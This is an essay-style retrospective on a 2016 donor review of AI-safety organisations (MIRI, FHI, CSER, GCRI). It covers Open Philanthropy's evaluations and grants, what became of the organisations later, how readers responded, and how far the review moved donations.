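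This was bad for MIRI's plan because nobody designs the way such a network reasons. MIRI had hoped its theories would inspire AI whose reasoning developers understood from the start. A developer may learn from *Logical Induction* what good reasoning about unproved statements looks like, but has no obvious way to build that knowledge into a network that learns billions of numbers from data. MIRI (2025) describes such AI as "grown, not crafted" in its public campaign.

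MIRI may still have been right about the danger. In 2016 its staff were already pessimistic about making advanced AI safe with existing machine-learning methods without a better theory. If they were right, the success of neural networks makes such a theory more valuable. But it would help only if someone finished it in time and developers used it, and both now look doubtful.

From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a new, more engineering-heavy programme, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed. In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had set up the team, but they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time because AI was advancing so fast.

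The team's departure also tested Larks's belief that nobody else would do this research if MIRI stopped. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), people who wanted the work to continue discussed finding another organisation to host it. One commenter later reported that it still had no host. Several former MIRI members had applied for money through a new network but had received relatively little, and it looked as though researchers would have to apply individually.

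No other institution had stepped in, much as Larks expected. But some of the research continued, and the corrected solution to the grain of truth problem, by Wyeth and colleagues, appeared in 2025. Funders may also have held back because they shared the doubts of MIRI's leaders. If so, the work was hard to replace partly because few people thought it would succeed, which is a poor reason to fund it.

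### The organisations since 2016

MIRI focused mainly on technical research until about 2022. Since then it has mostly tried to warn the public and policymakers about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to work out how governments could halt its development. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, four times its 2016 budget, but only a small amount of that on its own alignment research. In autumn 2026 it was running a news channel about AI and publishing a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance.

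People who gave in 2016 to support mathematics could not have known about this change, and their money was probably spent long before it. Anyone who kept giving out of habit would have ended up funding something other than mathematics. MIRI was unsure how many of its past funders would support the new work. Its 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, had a target of $6 million. It brought in just over $1.8 million and secured the full $1.6 million available in matching funds.

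The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said in its closing statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Larks had suggested that belonging to a university might protect a group from financial mismanagement, but at FHI it also gave a faculty the power to block the institute's fundraising.

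FHI seems to have closed mostly for administrative reasons. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he called an epitaph and admitted was not unbiased. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* summarises the report as saying that FHI might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. Oxford's statement, which readers quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, gave no reason but thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Neither account suggests that the research was poor. One offshoot, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already become independent.

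FHI has closed, but CSER, which had no research to show Larks in 2016, is still open. FLI helped to keep it going with a $1 million grant that paid for a five-year post for its director, Matthew Connelly, from July 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*. He soon left for Columbia University, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised a one-year replacement. By May 2026 CSER had a new director, S.M. Amadae, according to the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* news page.

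However, survival is a poor test of Larks's advice. FHI had three years after the post before the freeze on its fundraising, and more than seven before it closed, which was ample time to use a donation made that winter. To judge the advice properly, we would need to know what MIRI and FHI did only because of the extra money and what the other groups would have done with the same sum, and nobody can observe that.

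According to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), its core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022. When Barrett left for a US government job in late 2024, only Baum remained, and GCRI considered disbanding. Baum took full responsibility, though he thought funders and researchers preferred work on single risks to GCRI's work across all of them. A small gift might have mattered more to GCRI than to any other organisation on Larks's list, but GCRI never became the larger organisation such gifts might have helped to build.

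GCRI was still active in 2026. Baum (2026) lists new articles on AI and a report on militaries and catastrophic risk, written with four colleagues. Much of his recent work is about democracy. He now thinks experts like himself have relied too much on advising officials and should help citizens organise and press for better policy. MIRI has also turned to the public. Larks thought this approach would probably do more harm than good, but two of the three groups Larks chose to support have now adopted it.

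## Did other evaluators agree, and how did readers respond?

Open Philanthropy had studied MIRI much more closely than Larks could, and was less impressed. For a review earlier in 2016, MIRI picked five of its best papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written ones, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research would make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

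Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clear exception was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem-prover that reasons about itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor. They agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Larks had a similar worry about neural networks but still recommended MIRI.

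The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different papers. Open Philanthropy's reviewers read none of Larks's three favourite MIRI papers. Logical induction was still unpublished. MIRI presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside expert assessed it. Critch's paper on Löb's theorem and the grain of truth paper were not among the five papers they reviewed. The reviewers read two earlier papers on logical uncertainty, but Larks had not assessed either in any depth.

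Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, said that October that he had offered Open Philanthropy the grain of truth result, but it did not fit the funder's other criteria. If the goal had been to show technical skill, he might have sent that paper and Critch's instead of the two on logical uncertainty. He had warned beforehand that the chance of outside reviewers calling the logical uncertainty papers good was 8 percent for one and 20 percent for the other.

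The other objection was that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. This applied to the whole agenda, including Larks's favourite papers, so better papers would not have answered it. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion tentative, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Larks also admired *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which all four advisers had co-written, as well as the agent foundations work they doubted.

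Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000, and admitted that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Most of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. It might have misjudged the research, MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values before almost anyone else, and MIRI's staff had put so much time into the review that they deserved something in return.

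### The same choice for different reasons

Within days of Larks's post, Open Philanthropy published its staff's suggestions for individual donors. Dewey suggested MIRI and FHI, and took much of his case for MIRI from the critical review. His main reason was that MIRI was one of very few groups that worked only on AI risk and could use more money at once. He also wanted some people in the field to expect catastrophe and look for ways that standard methods could fail. At FHI he valued Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the work with DeepMind and the recent machine learning hires. FHI also had trouble paying for things that academic grants seldom cover, such as personal assistants.

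Nick Beckstead, who had led the review of MIRI, ranked MIRI first and FHI second among AI risk groups, the same order as Larks, because MIRI seemed to have the larger funding gap. But he had no strong opinion, and his first advice to undecided donors was to let someone better informed choose or to enter a donor lottery. In a lottery, donors pool their money and one winner decides where all of it goes, so only the winner has to do the research.

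Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained his first gift to MIRI in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*. His opinion of MIRI's approach had barely changed, but the AI safety field had. A few years earlier, he had thought it more urgent to draw in mainstream researchers. By 2016 others were doing that, and he thought they were short of people more than money. MIRI had just missed its fundraising target, so a donation was likely to fund extra work there. He guessed that this made MIRI 5 to 20 times more attractive to donors than to people choosing where to work, though he was very unsure of the number.

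Cotton-Barratt called the graduate student comparison "bemusingly unfair". He thought the reviewers had judged the difficulty of MIRI's theorems rather than its real contribution, which was to state new problems precisely. Steinhardt replied in the comments with passages from the outside reviews. One reviewer had asked why MIRI's chosen conditions were the right ones, and complained that a paper about reasoning with limited computing power did not discuss computing costs. Cotton-Barratt then accepted that the reviewers had considered the theory. He still gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt when it could not explain the value of its work, while Open Philanthropy suspected there might be less value to explain.

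Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued in the same thread that AI safety had no settled foundations yet, and that good research in such a field can take years to explain. If so, a donor learns little from finding a paper unconvincing, but could also keep funding research that never becomes convincing. Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of Salamon's argument, but suspected that MIRI put too little effort into clear explanations.

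The four recommendations were not independent. Dewey and Beckstead had worked on the same review with the same advisers, and Larks had read that review and Cotton-Barratt's post. Beckstead had worked at FHI, Cotton-Barratt still did, and Larks had been an intern at MIRI. Donors also had few groups to choose from once they ruled out those that already had enough money.

The agreement shows that a donor could doubt MIRI's papers and still have reasons to fund MIRI. It does little to support Larks's high opinion of those papers, since Dewey and Beckstead based their suggestions on other things and Cotton-Barratt based his mostly on the need for money and variety.

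### The 2017 grant and a lost bet

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the yearly rate of its first grant. Its main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher, whom it described as outstanding and interested in AI safety. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

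Gregory Lewis lost a $1,000 bet because of the decision. In 2016 Lewis, who later helped to review Larks's draft, had read Open Philanthropy's first report as a serious criticism of MIRI's competence. Soares blamed much of the criticism on poor communication and on papers unsuited to outside review. Lewis replied that he could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, and that this defence made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He bet Carl Shulman, at even odds, that the next review would not rate MIRI's research more favourably, with the loser paying the winner's choice of charity. When Lewis lost, Shulman chose MIRI, and Lewis accepted that it was doing better than he had thought.

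In February 2018 a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post complained that Open Philanthropy had justified a $500,000 grant at length but a grant more than seven times larger in a few lines. The commenter had asked for the basis of the decision, and Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The commenter thought a panel should make such decisions, and pointed out that *Logical Induction* had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

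The grant supports Larks's judgement, reached ten months earlier, that *Logical Induction* was an impressive piece of work. Larks had called the paper a significant part of the case for MIRI. But the new support came from one expert, and Open Philanthropy had looked for some time before finding anyone so enthusiastic, which makes it weaker evidence than if the first person asked had given the same opinion. The grant also does not settle whether the research would make AI safer, or whether MIRI was a better choice than FHI.

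### What readers said

Readers were grateful. One wrote that the post was many times more valuable because nobody had made such a detailed comparison before, and another asked Larks to do it again the next year. In December 2017, a commenter called it "the forum's equal most upvoted post of all time". *Timeline of AI safety* lists the start of the annual series among the notable events of 2016.

Few commenters tested the ranking, though. In the most detailed comment, someone who worked with FHI and CSER made a case for GCRI. The commenter praised the analyses GCRI produced on a very small budget, its willingness to share expertise and contacts, and its efforts to bring new people into the field. GCRI was also less able than some of the other organisations to win large grants, so it had never had the chance to show what it could do with more money. The commenter thought the argument was stronger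 for catastrophic risks in general than for AI alone. Larks's method put GCRI at the same disadvantage as a new group without an endowment. The case is also more credible because the commenter worked with organisations that might compete with GCRI for donations.

An employee of the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, pointed out that Larks had left out the institute although it had published several papers related to AI safety. Another reader suggested that the employee should have disclosed working there, which the employee had thought was obvious from the links.

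One commenter asked why Larks was splitting the donation. A gift of $2,000 would have increased MIRI's 2016 spending by about 0.1 percent, too little to change how much good the next dollar would do there, so if MIRI was the best choice for the first dollar, it was almost certainly the best for the last. Splitting makes more sense for an adviser with many followers. If those followers together sent MIRI $500,000, it might run out of its best uses for the money, and the next dollar might do more at FHI. The commenter said GiveWell had split its recommendation that year for this reason. Larks did not answer in the thread.

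The second edition drew more technical replies. Larks had been puzzled by a paper of Critch's about two people who share an AI but disagree about the facts. Under the deal it describes, the AI gradually gives more weight to the values of whoever predicts better. A commenter explained that this works like a bet, which both people accept because each expects to win. Another paper's author replied that Larks's objection was the paper's point, but admitted that the presentation could be better. These replies partly made up for Larks's limits as a generalist, but they came after readers had seen the original judgement.

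### Did it move any money?

MIRI used the post to ask for money, listing Larks's evaluation on its fundraising page with those of Dewey, Beckstead and Cotton-Barratt as "external endorsements" (MIRI 2016), though that label overstates Dewey's support. The autumn fundraiser had brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its target. By 22 December, nine days after Larks's post, MIRI had made up the difference. But it credited donors from both November and December, so some gave before Larks published the post. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI thanked the year-end donors but didn't say what had persuaded them.

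Four days before its fundraiser closed, MIRI had only about $384,000. Lewis suspected that Open Philanthropy's critical review had put some donors off, and Soares was concerned that donors might expect Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's needs. But about $205,000 arrived in the last four days, so some donors had just been late.

Peter (2016) linked to Larks's post in *The AI Safety Landscape* and also gave to MIRI that month, but he did not credit the post for his donation. He thought MIRI's usual donors had lost enthusiasm now that mainstream researchers shared its concerns, and that this would tempt charities to raise money by picking fights. He made his modest gift partly in response to that.

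GCRI received no obvious windfall either. Its spending fell by almost a third in 2017, to $117,000, apparently because grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. That fall could hide a small rise in donations. One reader said in 2017 that giving-season posts like Larks's affected their donations more than a year-round blog would, so the reviews probably influenced some donations. There is no evidence of how much money was involved, and no public count like the one GiveWell publishes for its own recommendations.

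### Later editions and successors

By the 2017 edition, CSER had a web page listing some of its research. Larks noted the improvement, but the criticism may not have caused it, since CSER had already said in 2016 that papers were on the way. A commenter who had once been CSER's only employee thought the criticism was unfair. Larks had written of "multiple years", but CSER's first researcher arrived in autumn 2015, so it had had about a year to produce research by the time of the review.

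FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review. Larks was disappointed, because FHI had an impressive list of publications and would have been a strong candidate. Larks' recommendation changed to significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. Larks called GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". It is hard to infer Larks' opinion of FHI from the change, since Larks had agreed not to judge it. FHI returned in later editions.

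In 2018, Larks still compared each group's research with its budget, but also looked at its financial reserves. To see how urgently a group needed money, Larks divided its cash and grants by the part of next year's budget that it had not yet funded. A group with $1 million in hand and $2 million still to raise for the year would have half a year's reserves. Larks thought a year's worth was usually enough.

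The same edition showed how heavily Larks' method relied on published work. MIRI had announced that it would keep most of its new results private, and had published almost nothing that year. Larks accepted that some research might be too dangerous to publish, but noted that a group could also use secrecy to hide failure. One possible solution was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it. Small donors would then have to trust them, much as Open Philanthropy had asked people to trust its anonymous reviewer. In one of the last editions, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation under review.

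Since the series ended, Michael Dickens has published his own comparisons. His top five candidates in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) were the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and MIRI. Like Larks, he set aside good groups that did not need the money, including FLI. But he favours policy and advocacy, which Larks mostly left out, because he considers such work much more neglected than technical research, as he explains in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). Both lists include MIRI, which Larks chose for its mathematics and Dickens chose after it had turned to warning the public.

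A reader also corrected the account in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* of how a large fund's matching grants work. Dickens calls these reviews shallow, and they do not go through a year's papers as Larks did. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* goes further than Dickens on policy but does not compare charities one by one. It argues that research is not badly short of money, and that donors should fund political advocacy even if they lose the tax deduction.
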